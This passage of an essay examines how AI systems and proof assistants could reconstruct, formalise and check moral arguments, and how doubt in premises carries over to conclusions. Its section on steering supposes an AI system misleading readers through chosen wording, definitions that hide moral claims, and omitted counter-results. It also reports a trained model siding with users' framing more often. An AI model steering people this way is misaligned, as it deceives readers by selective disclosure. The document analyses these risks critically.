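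Requiring validity distorts arguments most when they were never meant to be deductive. Ryu and colleagues found that the 2025 engine often distorted arguments from past cases. Someone who argues that a surveillance law will be abused because three earlier ones were means that abuse is likely. To make the argument valid without changing its conclusion, a model might add the premise that every surveillance law is abused, which is a much stronger claim and easy to refute.

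The 2026 engine can instead add a *connecting premise*, "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." This avoids attributing a false generalisation to the author, but adding such a premise makes any argument valid. In the peer-review project, the added conditionals were often so obvious that Ryu and colleagues could give them no weight. In a moral argument, however, the step from the facts to the verdict is usually what people disagree about.

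Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, give a language model a premise and a claim, tell it whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it, and ask for the unstated steps that would show this. From "the weather report predicts rain" to "you should take an umbrella", the missing step is that people should take umbrellas when the report predicts rain. If told that the two conflict, a capable model could have supplied a different step, perhaps that the wind will be too strong for umbrellas. It is reasonable to specify the relation, because human annotators had already marked it in the texts Feng and Hunter use, but a premise produced this way shows only that the inference can be completed.

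The solver also treats two phrases as the same if their similarity score is high enough, so a walking tiger counts as a moving tiger. That match is harmless, but if the solver matched "harmful" with "wrong" in a moral argument, it would accept an inference that philosophers have disputed for centuries.

A supplied premise can obscure whether an argument is moral, as in an example from Pirozelli and colleagues, whose system draws argument maps. The source text argues that a teacher "will have to" pass every student because the college needs their fees. The system added that the teacher "is obliged or compelled" to follow the board's priorities. If the text means that the board would put pressure on the teacher, the argument is a prediction and perhaps a complaint. If it means that the teacher has a duty to obey, the argument is a moral one with a very doubtful premise. The added premise covers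 both readings, so a reader could accept it as a description of college politics and then take the conclusion as a statement of duty.

### New proofs in population ethics

All these systems start from an existing argument. A harder test is to ask an AI system for a new one. In an informal trial some time after 2023, a blogger asked Claude in three separate sessions for a new impossibility proof in moral philosophy. The blogger, who did not name the version of Claude, checked the proofs only quickly and found them disappointing.

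- One showed that people cannot escape Arrhenius's impossibility result by being uncertain which moral theory is right. The blogger found this somewhat interesting but fairly obvious.
- Another was about a theory that values both total welfare and reducing the worst complaint any individual has. It showed that such a theory either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. The definition of a complaint did all the work, and the part about total welfare was irrelevant.
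- The last showed that no AI agent can satisfy five plausible conditions on how it should behave. It was a special case of Sen's theorem of 1970 on unanimity and private spheres.

A closer reader of the first proof explained why its result was obvious. Arrhenius's theorem covers every complete and transitive ranking of populations, including any that someone reaches by weighting several theories by how likely they are. The reader also found that the proof introduced an axiom called Agreement and never used it. In its commentary, Claude came close to saying this, then defended the axiom, and finally acknowledged that the result held without it.

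The reader did not check a second proof about population ethics but thought it looked sloppy. One of its axioms required a ranking of any two populations that differ by at most "some fixed bounded amount", a phrase the formal statement explained with examples. But any two finite populations differ by some bounded amount, so unless the axiom specifies the bound, it covers every pair and amounts to completeness. Someone who accepted it as a modest claim about small changes would have accepted the premise the mere-addition argument depends on.

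A proof assistant would have helped with some of this. Claude could not have written "for example" in a Lean axiom, and a tool that traces assumptions would have shown that Agreement was unused. But the software would have accepted the special case of Sen's theorem, since it was correct. Three sessions with one unnamed model are weak evidence about what current systems can do, and the reader suspected that the model had not been using extended reasoning. The reader had also found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy in general. This may be because developers can train models on mathematical problems with checkable answers, while much of the philosophical reasoning in the models' training data is bad.

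### A comparison with mathematics

AI systems have done far better in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) cites a claim that Claude has written a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected channels form at random, as in porous rock. An infinite channel exists above a critical density of open links but not below it, and the conjecture is that none exists exactly at the critical density, in any dimension.

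Mathematicians had agreed on that statement long before any AI system tried to prove it. They know why it matters and share the axioms, so they learn most of what they want to know when a kernel accepts the proof. When Claude chose axioms for population ethics, nobody had posed the question in advance, and choosing the axioms was most of the contribution.

Some AI-generated mathematics also remains unverified. OpenAI warned that its results without formal proofs could contain errors. The formalisation gap remains too, and a formal proof may not show that the prose proof beside it is correct. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), a study of AI-generated mathematics, cites a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which argues that checking an AI system's translation in Lean "does not guarantee correct natural language proofs". When a system translates a prose proof into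 Lean, it may repair a faulty step or prove the result another way, and Lean's kernel checks only the translated proof.

This hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but in ethics people often accept a conclusion because of the reasons in the prose. Singh's theorem about lying had the same problem, since the checked proof did not use the explanation that nobody would believe a universal liar.

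Some formal work in mathematics concentrates on assumptions. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an archive of formal proofs maintained by AI systems, lists a paper on "assumption accounting" for Robert Aumann's agreement theorem. Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree about the probability of an event if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Few real people meet those conditions, so a precise list of them is more useful than another proof, and the same is true of moral theorems.

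### Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict

Most tests of AI systems on moral questions do not assess premises. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examined 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025. All but one tested the verdicts that models reach, and 75% compared those verdicts with a reference standard such as the majority view of paid annotators. Only 39% assessed the quality of the reasoning, often with basic consistency checks or people's subjective ratings. None investigated whether the justification a model gives is the actual basis for its verdict.

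For most moral questions, Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether its verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. They think matching a reference verdict is the wrong goal for these questions because reasonable people disagree about them. To assess the reasons, they propose dividing moral justification into steps and comparing a model with human experts at each step. A good justification would be a valid argument that identifies the morally relevant features of a case and links them to reasons.

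That is close to a conditional moral result, and Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the connection more exact. They distinguish between predicting which judgements a population would make and producing a judgement together with a valid derivation of it from a given moral theory and the relevant facts. A model can do either without the other. For instance, measuring how much weight a model gives to harm does not show whether it can apply a theory. A utilitarian and a Kantian both give weight to harm, but the utilitarian adds up harms across everyone affected, while the Kantian forbids using a person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent.

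Whether the stated argument produced the model's verdict matters less for a conditional moral result, because the argument's validity doesn't depend on its origin and a reader can judge its premises. The origin does matter for predicting what the model will do in the next case, because a justification written after the verdict may have no influence there.

Snoswell and colleagues also point out that nearly all the papers give the model a scenario with the relevant facts already selected, which they compare to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model". Only one of the 69 papers gave a model raw information and left it to identify what mattered. The reconstruction studies have a similar limitation, because a philosopher or a journalist has already decided what the argument is about. These studies show how well a model finds premises in a text, but there is much less evidence about how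 well it finds the premises that bear on a situation nobody has yet described in moral terms.

They hope that a large stock of good moral reasoning would let developers train a program to recognise it, and then train models to produce it. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried a simpler version of this at Google DeepMind. A solver confirmed that in 156 of 185 candidate dilemmas from classic novels, a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small model, Gemma 4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters, wrote eight competing arguments about each confirmed dilemma and learned from its own judgements of which were better. Before training, the model agreed with people's preferences 78.5% of the time when its judgement of two arguments did not depend on their order.

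The trained model became more decisive. On difficult dilemmas, reordering the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before, accepted a user's framing of a situation slightly more often, and picked the correct moral of a fable 53.4% of the time, down from 56.5%. It used "must" and "should" more often in its arguments and made fewer concessions. A larger model with a better judge might do better, but here rewarding good arguments mainly changed how they sounded. The solver had checked that each dilemma was a real conflict, but nothing checked whether the arguments followed from their premises.

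## Are the premises easier to judge than the conclusion?

Conditional moral results depend on people judging premises more reliably than conclusions. The studies of argument mapping and AI reconstruction did not test whether people do this. The evidence comes mainly from philosophers' experience with their own arguments, a survey of their opinions and some probability theory.

### Reasons to expect an advantage

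Premises are often simpler than the conclusion they support. A reader of the mere-addition argument, for example, can ask whether one extra person with a good life makes an outcome worse without picturing a vast population.

A reader can also reuse a judgement. Three of Arrhenius's theorems described earlier rely on Egalitarian Dominance, so anyone who has thought that principle through once need not do so again. Six premises form twenty different sets of three, so six careful judgements could help a reader assess up to twenty arguments. A mistake about one premise could affect up to ten of those arguments, because each premise belongs to ten of the twenty sets.

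Listing the premises also helps people see where they disagree. After Diamond objected to one of Harsanyi's axioms, later writers could argue about that axiom instead of about utilitarianism as a whole.

Philosophers seem to agree more about conditionals than about the views those conditionals connect. In *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, Frances lists three kinds of claim that he thinks nearly all specialists accept. Some are basic, for example that a person can hold a true belief without knowing it to be true. Others are about reasons, for example that a certain theory faces a serious objection. The rest are conditionals. A philosopher who denies that anyone knows anything may still agree that if people do know things, they know some of them without relying on experience. A philosopher who favours consequentialism may agree that if it is false, virtue ethics is true.

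Frances estimates that more than 90% of specialists would accept many of the basic claims, but this is a guess. The philosopher in the last example accepts the conditional because she thinks all duty-based theories are false, and a Kantian would reject it. Satisfying the Kantian would require adding "and duty-based theories are false" to the antecedent. Frances acknowledges that one has to put a good deal into the antecedent to win agreement. Philosophers then agree about what follows from what, which a proof assistant could have checked, and all their disagreement is about the antecedent.

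Specialists' agreement on a premise is also a poor guide to whether other people, such as patients or members of parliament, will find it simple. Frances thinks that few of his basic claims are obvious to non-philosophers, and that a student may need months of reading just to understand the claims about reasons.

### Denying a premise

The philosopher David Chalmers is less hopeful. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), he argues that scientists and mathematicians can reach surprising conclusions from observations and axioms that hardly anyone in their field will deny, but that philosophers' arguments for surprising conclusions nearly always include a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much.

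Opponents who are sure that a conclusion is false often work backwards to find the premise they must deny, and then deny it. This may commit them to something they hadn't expected, but they can usually accept it. A utilitarian who meets a troubling example, for instance, can move to two-level utilitarianism, on which people should mostly follow ordinary moral rules because doing so has the best results. Chalmers thinks arguments therefore tend to produce more sophisticated versions of each view, and seldom agreement.

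He doesn't expect formal methods to change this. A mathematical result bears on a philosophical question only when combined with a premise that connects the two, and that premise is often about as controversial as the conclusion. Harsanyi's theorem, for example, supports utilitarianism only if one also accepts Bernoulli's Hypothesis.

In the survey that Chalmers cites, philosophers agree more about one verdict than about the theories that might support it. In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, put thirty questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, and about 47% of them replied. One question was about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Of the respondents, 68% accepted or leaned towards diverting it, and 8% were against. On moral theories, 26% chose deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18%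 virtue ethics, and the rest gave other answers. So if someone derived the verdict from consequentialism, at least 44% of respondents would accept the conclusion without favouring the premise.

Whole moral theories are unusually ambitious premises. Far more people would accept that five deaths are worse than one. But this doesn't imply that anyone should divert the trolley, since killing someone may be worse than letting several people die. Reaching that verdict requires another premise about killing, and people who disagree about the trolley will disagree about that premise.

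Chalmers concedes that a premise some people deny may still be true, that other people may know it is true, and that some denials may be unreasonable. He also grants that an argument can persuade someone who has no settled view, provided that the support for its premises doesn't come from considerations too close to the conclusion. He finds that arguments move people more on questions where their commitments are weak. On his account, conditional moral results should be most useful to readers who haven't yet made up their minds.

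Readers can also correct some kinds of premise more easily than others. *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy* (Beebee 2018) gives an everyday example. Someone claims that you would have missed the bus if your alarm hadn't gone off, but changes their mind when you reply that you were already awake. When two philosophers judge a thought experiment differently, there is usually no such fact to point to. In the debate about climate engineering, engineers could similarly show that the premise that research would require large field tests is wrong, but they could not do the same for the premise that the side effects outweigh the benefits.

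### The price of a position

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that arguments can establish what we must give up to accept a position, but not whether we should accept it. He and Stephanie Lewis made the point in a 1970 dialogue about holes. Argle holds that holes are material objects, roughly the material that lines them. Bargle objects that this violates common sense. They come to agree about what Argle's theory implies and how far it departs from ordinary opinion. Argle says they "agree in principle" and "are only haggling". He is willing to accept the departure, and Bargle thinks it is too great.

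Lewis wrote in 1983, in a passage that Beebee quotes, that in philosophical argument "we measure the price" of a view, and that perhaps we can do so more or less conclusively. A conditional moral result does this for a moral position by showing which claims someone must give up to hold it. The four rankings of populations that each violate one claim in the mere-addition argument form a short list of such options. An AI system could extend the list far beyond what any philosopher has time to work out, and a proof assistant could check every entry. Two readers could agree on the whole list and still disagree about which claim to give up.

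Beebee goes further and argues that in many such disputes neither side knows that it is right. In her example, a visitor to a zoo takes an animal for a zebra. An equally sensible companion thinks it is a painted mule, having read that the zoo is short of money and replaces dead animals with cheaper ones in disguise. Neither has decisive evidence, and Beebee concludes that neither is entitled to claim to know what the animal is. On this view, a reader who finds a moral premise obvious ought to become less sure of it on learning that equally careful people reject it.

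Beebee therefore proposes that philosophy pursue the more modest aim of discovering which combinations of opinions remain stable under examination. That would be a reasonable aim for an AI system too. But people who have to act must choose one of the stable combinations, and they can't work out which one just from knowing that several exist.

### How uncertainty adds up

People are rarely certain of moral premises, so it matters how doubts about the premises affect the conclusion. Suppose we measure confidence as a probability and call a claim's *uncertainty* 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The philosopher Ernest Adams made this bound central to his logic of probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes first proved it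 in 1966.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the proof with a matchbox. The box is 1 unit long and holds two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, lying lengthwise. End to end they would measure 1.7, so inside the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. If the matches stand for two premises with those probabilities, the overlap is the probability that both are true. A conclusion that follows from the premises is true whenever both are, so its probability is at least 0.7, and its uncertainty is at most 0.1 + 0.2, the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Each further premise can shorten the overlap by the amount of its own uncertainty.

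The table gives the lowest probability that a conclusion can have when every premise has the same probability.

| Number of premises | Each at 0.9 | Each at 0.95 | Each at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Five premises with probability 0.9 each therefore guarantee only that the conclusion has probability at least 0.5, and ten guarantee nothing. A fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner shows that these bounds can't be improved. Each ticket has probability 0.9 of losing. If the premises are that each of the first five tickets will lose, they imply that all five will lose, which has probability 0.5. If there is such a premise for all ten tickets, they imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in general the bound given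 by the sum of the premises' uncertainties can't be improved if the premises are consistent and none is redundant.

These are worst cases. If the premises were independent, five at 0.9 would all be true with probability 0.59, and ten with probability 0.35. The conclusion may also be true for reasons the argument leaves out. But a reader who has only judged the premises one by one doesn't know how they depend on one another, and can rely only on the minimum probability. Ryu and colleagues' reconstructions had about eight premises on average. A reader who was 90% sure of each premise in such an argument could be only 20% sure of its conclusion without inconsistency.

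The form would therefore have to ask readers how sure they are of each premise, not just whether they accept it, even though their answers will be rough. A reader may reasonably accept each of eight premises while the conclusion is still probably false. Edgington compares this with an author who believes every statement in her book but is sure, as anyone would be, that the book contains some error.

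Readers can get a tighter bound than the simple sum if there is more than one route to a conclusion. Suppose an argument that Lena ought to return a book has three premises: a rule that whoever borrows a book or promises to return it ought to return it, the fact that she borrowed the book, and the fact that she promised to return it. The argument needs the rule but only one of the other two premises. If the uncertainties are 0.1 for the rule and 0.2 for each of the others, the simple sum is 0.5. Adams proved a tighter bound that counts the two interchangeable premises at half weight, which gives 0.3. Software that deletes redundant premises makes an argument easier to read, but it can remove the protection that a second route provides.

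### Reasoning from the conclusion back to the premises

The same inequality constrains readers who start from the conclusion. A reader who gives the conclusion a probability of 0.05 must assign the premises uncertainties that add up to at least 0.95. If there are two premises, their average probability can't exceed 0.525, so the reader has to seriously doubt at least one of them. If there are ten, the reader can be 90.5% sure of each, so a sceptic can reject the conclusion of a long argument without seriously doubting any single premise.

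Working backwards is therefore legitimate, and in extreme cases it is plainly right. If a valid argument implied that burning babies for fun is permissible, a sensible reader would conclude that some premise was false before finding out which. Lewis took this attitude to many philosophical arguments against common sense. He thought it far more likely that such an argument "has gone astray" than that its incredible conclusion is true (quoted on the blog Leiter Reports, 2024). Nolan, in *Lewis's Philosophical Method*, doubts that any interesting claim is secure enough to justify dismissing every argument against it. Nolan would give common sense a great deal of weight but accept that an argument could overturn it.

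Most cases are less clear. If a reader gives the conclusion of a valid argument a probability of 0.05 and each of its two premises 0.9, at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, but the argument doesn't show which. The reader should first doubt judgements that have a known source of error, such as the difficulty of picturing large numbers or a personal stake in the result.

Whether a claim counts as a premise can also affect how sure we must be of the conclusion. Edgington contrasts test marks with a tennis competition. If you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you must be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But being equally sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue puts no limit on how sure or unsure you may be that Mary will beat Sue. Some philosophers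 think that "better than" works like marks, so that anyone who doubts its transitivity has misunderstood the phrase, and transitivity adds no uncertainty to the argument. Others think that it might work like tennis, so they have to add their doubt about transitivity to their doubts about the other premises.

In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai, who doubted that people can evaluate AI systems' philosophy, pointed to a different weakness of moral argument. Once someone has verified a proof in a consistent system, nobody needs to worry that another proof will establish the opposite, but another moral argument can always call the last one into question. Dai wrote that, for all we know, someone who reasons about fairness may be taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

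A proof assistant provides the missing assurance only within one consistent set of premises, since a different set may imply the opposite. Suppose a reader assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two premises that imply a conclusion, and later 0.9 to each of two others that imply its negation. The four premises can't all be true, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, but the reader's add up to only 0.4. At least one of these probabilities of 0.9 is too high, and a reader who had seen only one of the arguments couldn't have noticed.

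In the discussion beneath the post, a critic compared moral philosophers to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned loosely about numbers and quarreled over irrational ones. Later mathematicians still made the subject precise. Dai answered that the claim was only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so might be impossible. Asked for another subject like that, Dai suggested the question of which sets really exist.

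### Axioms that mathematicians accept for their consequences

Dai's suggestion raises a problem for anyone who hopes to copy mathematics, because mathematicians sometimes judge their theorems before their axioms. Bertrand Russell argued in a 1907 lecture at Cambridge that axioms are often more doubtful than the theorems they imply. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead later took more than 300 pages of *Principia Mathematica* (1910) to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, but the proof didn't make readers more confident of the sum. They defended one of the book's most disputed axioms largely because nearly certain results follow from it.

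Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, gives a modern example, the axiom of replacement in set theory. Under this axiom, if a rule assigns an object to each member of a set, those objects also form a set. The axiom is hardly self-evident, since it implies that there are enormous infinite numbers. But it also implies that a number exists for the length of the ordering that puts all the even numbers before all the odd ones. Set theorists want this number, and the older axioms don't provide it. In Clarke-Doane's view, replacement is plausible because it yields such results, much as a law of physics is plausible because it predicts what people observe.

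Kurt Gödel suggested in 1947 that an axiom might have so many checkable consequences that mathematicians would have to accept it even if it had no appeal of its own. The philosopher Penelope Maddy distinguished such *extrinsic* reasons for an axiom from *intrinsic* ones, which come from the idea of a set itself, and documented how often set theorists rely on extrinsic reasons.

Consequences can also refute an axiom that survived inspection. The German logician Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a principle that allowed any condition to define a collection. Frege had some doubts about it, but nobody saw that it was false until Russell considered the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. If that collection is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Russell reported the contradiction to Frege in 1902, when the second volume of Frege's work was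 in press. Mathematicians now restrict which conditions can define a collection, and the systems of reverse mathematics restrict them further.

Establishing a consequence of a premise supports the premise more when the consequence was less probable beforehand. Suppose a premise has probability 0.5 and implies a claim that has probability 0.6. If someone then establishes the claim, the probability of the premise rises to 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.83. If the claim had already had probability 0.95, establishing it would raise the probability of the premise only to about 0.53. This kind of support requires establishing the consequence independently of the premise, which mathematicians can sometimes do, for example by proving the same result from weaker axioms. In ethics, people usually have only their judgement of the consequence. If they ignored that judgement when assessing the premises,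 they would lose much of their evidence about them.

### How far ethics resembles mathematics

The philosopher John Rawls used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state people reach by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Someone may give up a judgement to keep a principle, or a principle to keep a firm judgement. Clarke-Doane argues that mathematicians arrive at their axioms in much the same way. Proofs show which combinations of beliefs are possible, and mathematicians then decide whether to keep an axiom or the belief that conflicts with it.

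Clarke-Doane argues that mathematicians disagree about axioms in every area of the subject, in reply to the obvious objection that mathematicians agree and moral philosophers don't. Hermann Weyl rejected the principle that bounded sets of real numbers have least upper bounds. George Boolos doubted that every set has a set of all its subsets. Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. Few people reject or doubt these axioms, but Clarke-Doane thinks what matters is the share who disagree among those with an opinion. Most mathematicians have no serious view about which axioms are true, because their work is to find out what follows from them.

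If Clarke-Doane is right, mathematicians' agreement is mostly about conditionals, as Frances thinks philosophers' agreement is. But reverse mathematics shows that a great many standard theorems follow from weak systems that even a predicativist accepts, so mathematicians can usually carry on without settling their disputes about axioms. Philosophers who disagree about mere addition have no comparable body of conclusions about population that all of them accept. A mathematician can also leave a theorem's hypotheses open indefinitely, whereas a government deciding how much to spend to benefit future generations has to act as if some premise were true.

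Moral philosophers agree on some claims. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong, except those who think there are no moral truths, just as nobody denies that 1 + 1 = 2 except those who think there are no mathematical truths. But such claims don't support many interesting conclusions. Most rival moral theories agree that burning babies for fun is wrong, and Nelson's unorthodox arithmetic is consistent with 1 + 1 = 2.

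Moral disagreement also tends to follow personal and religious commitments. Clarke-Doane thinks this makes it weaker evidence against self-evident moral truths than disagreement about axioms is against self-evident mathematical ones, because bias might explain it. But these commitments also make it harder to rely on readers to judge premises, since a reader with a stake in a moral conclusion has a motive to reject whichever premise leads to it, while few people have such a stake in the axiom of replacement.

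Franklin (2004), in *On the Parallel Between Mathematics and Morals*, defends a closer parallel. He rejects "if-thenism", the view that mathematicians choose their axioms arbitrarily and merely work out what follows. He thinks people can understand why a basic principle is true. Anyone can see that two rows of three dots are also three columns of two, so 2 × 3 must equal 3 × 2. Franklin thinks people can similarly come to see that other people's lives have the same worth as their own. He cites the psychologist Jean Piaget's interviews with young children about a boy who ran after a lost ball several times, after which the others asked him to fetch it every time. A six-year-old said this was unfair because another boy should go.

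If ethics had an axiom as clear as that, readers could judge it without looking at its consequences. But Franklin admits that equal worth can't settle every moral question by itself. Suppose a lifeboat can't hold everyone in it. The passengers might draw lots, or the oldest might go overboard first because they have the fewest years to lose. Both proposals treat the passengers as equals. Choosing between them requires a further premise about whether the years someone stands to lose are relevant, and people disagree about that. Franklin's principle is better at excluding proposals, such as throwing out the poorest first, since anyone who thinks wealth matters would have to show why. Chalmers notes a similar pattern in philosophy generally, where people agree more readily that a view is wrong than on which view is right.

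### When the premises are enough

Judging the premises is enough when there are few of them, the reader is nearly sure of each, and the reader has no firm view of the conclusion. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee has no opinion yet on a new question about allocating organs, but its members are 97% sure of each of three premises that together imply an answer. They should then be at least 91% sure of that answer. Since nothing else they believe conflicts with it, they don't need to judge it directly.

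A conditional moral result helps readers judge its conclusion only if they could accept the premises without first accepting the conclusion, so a premise that merely weighs the reasons in the case at issue would not help them.

If the members had been confident that the answer was wrong, the argument would show only that their opinions conflict. They would then have to judge the conclusion too, weighing their confidence in it against their confidence in each premise. Checking what else the premises imply would help, as it did with Frege's principle. The members would have a second reason to doubt the premises if they also implied that organs should go to people who were certain to die within a day. They would have more reason to change their minds about the new case if the premises gave the right answer in a dozen familiar ones.

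The required confidence in each premise also rises with the number of premises. To be at least 90% sure of a conclusion from eight premises, a reader who is equally sure of them all needs to be 98.75% sure of each. People can be that sure of some factual premises and a few nearly undisputed moral ones, but seldom of a disputed moral premise. Readers of longer arguments will therefore usually have to judge the conclusion too.

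## Can whoever chooses the premises steer the conclusion?

A reader who judges premises one at a time sees only the premises that someone has chosen to present. A collection of conditional moral results can mislead even if every result in it is correct. An AI system, or the company that runs it, could mislead readers by choosing the most attractive wording of a premise, hiding a moral claim in a definition, leaving out results that point the other way, or arranging examples to make a principle look better. A proof assistant would not detect any of this, because none of it requires a false theorem.

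### The same premises in other words

Suppose a government is deciding how having a child should affect a couple's tax, and an adviser can offer either of two sets of premises.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | A poor couple with a child should pay £1,000 less than a poor couple without one. | A poor couple without a child should pay £1,000 more than a poor couple with one. |
| Second premise | The reduction for having a child should be no larger for rich couples than for poor ones. | The surcharge for having no child should be no larger for rich couples than for poor ones. |

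Both sets imply that a rich couple without a child should pay at most £1,000 more tax than a rich couple with one. The sets are also logically equivalent, because "reduction" and "surcharge" both refer to the childless couple's tax minus the parents' tax.

The economist Thomas Schelling used a version of this case in his teaching. His students objected to giving rich parents a larger reduction, which commits them to the second premise of set A. They also objected to charging poor childless couples as large a surcharge as rich ones, which means rejecting the second premise of set B. An adviser can therefore show people set A if the aim is to have the conclusion accepted, or set B if the aim is to have it rejected.

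Experts are open to this kind of influence too. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Among philosophers who had not yet seen a similar scenario, 32% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 79% chose it when they read about deaths. Among the non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

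The psychologist David Mandel has argued that such answers may be reasonable. People might take "200 will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, in which case the two descriptions are not equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people who read the sentences this way should do so every time, yet the effect of the wording shrank in the second scenario each person saw. Experts should also have realised that the numbers were meant to be exact, but the wording affected them as much as it did non-experts.

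### Moral claims inside definitions

Few people would deny that exploiting someone is wrong. Suppose a formal argument uses this as a premise and defines exploitation as profiting from a deal with a person who has no acceptable alternative. With a few facts about a poor region, the argument implies that a factory owner there acts wrongly by hiring anyone at a profit. A reader who checks the premises but not the definition sees only a truism and some economic facts.

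Replacing the word with its definition turns the premise into "It is wrong to profit from a deal with a person who has no acceptable alternative". That would make it wrong for the only surgeon in town to charge a fee for removing a burst appendix. Readers would not see this problem in Lean's list of axioms, because the list omits definitions.

An author can move a disputed premise into a definition. For example, someone who defines "amount of well-being" by people's choices between gambles no longer has to list Bernoulli's Hypothesis as a premise when arguing from Harsanyi's theorem to utilitarianism. The argument then has one fewer premise and looks more secure, but a reader who thinks that amounts of well-being have nothing to do with gambles has as much reason to object as before.

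### Results left out

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't legally lie but can leave out facts. Boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, so the arguer mentions this box's blue stamp and omits any signs that the box is empty. A glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, calls this *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

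A system that offers conditional moral results could do the same. Suppose a principle gives sensible answers in eight familiar cases and absurd answers in four. If the system reports only the eight, every report is true, but a careful reader who tests the principle by its consequences will conclude that it passed.

The same thing can happen with whole arguments. A reader may be nearly sure of the premises of two arguments with opposite conclusions, and will notice the conflict only after seeing both. A system that knows both arguments can choose which conclusion the reader believes by presenting only one. It would then be disclosing what Lewis calls the "price" of one position but not of the other.

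A reader who suspects steering should ask what the system would have produced if it had been set up to support the opposite conclusion. If it could have found an equally good argument, finding this one is no evidence for the conclusion. The argument is still valid, so the reader still has to give up a premise or accept the conclusion, but they should be less sure of the premises than they were before seeing what else followed.

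### The order of examples

People often judge a general premise by trying it on examples, so the choice and order of examples affects whether they accept it. The best-known evidence concerns the *doctrine of double effect*, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. Philosophers use it to explain why it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley away from five people when this kills one person as a side effect (the Switch case), but not to push someone in front of it when their death is the means of saving the five (the Push case).

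Earlier experiments had shown that people's judgements of such cases depend on which they see first. Some philosophers replied that the participants were untrained and that experts would do better. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, discusses this argument as the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*. According to Cushman and Greene (2011), the sample included about 280 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Participants rated cases in different orders, and the philosophers' ratings depended on the order as much as other people's did. Those who saw Push first tended to rate Push and Switch the same, but only about half of those who saw Switch first did.

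After all the participants had read the same cases, they said whether using a death as a means is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, against 46% of those who had seen Push first. The gap grew when the researchers also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who kills someone and one who gets home safely. When both pairs were in the order that favoured treating the cases differently, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with a PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

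A reader who favours particularism objected in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that adjusting principles to fit judgements about cases is the proper way to do moral theory. Schwitzgebel answered that the philosophers' judgements had depended on the order of the cases, which they would not defend as relevant. Seeking reflective equilibrium would then build the effect of that order into the principles.

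The later study, with 497 philosophers, confirmed only part of this. Order still affected judgements of cases. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated Switch the same as Push, or as a variant called Drop, rose from 26% to 56%. But order had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine. With Switch first, 59% endorsed it, and with Switch second, 62% did. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 12 points in one direction to 6 in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the different mix of cases, or instructions asking half the participants to reflect, may explain the change.

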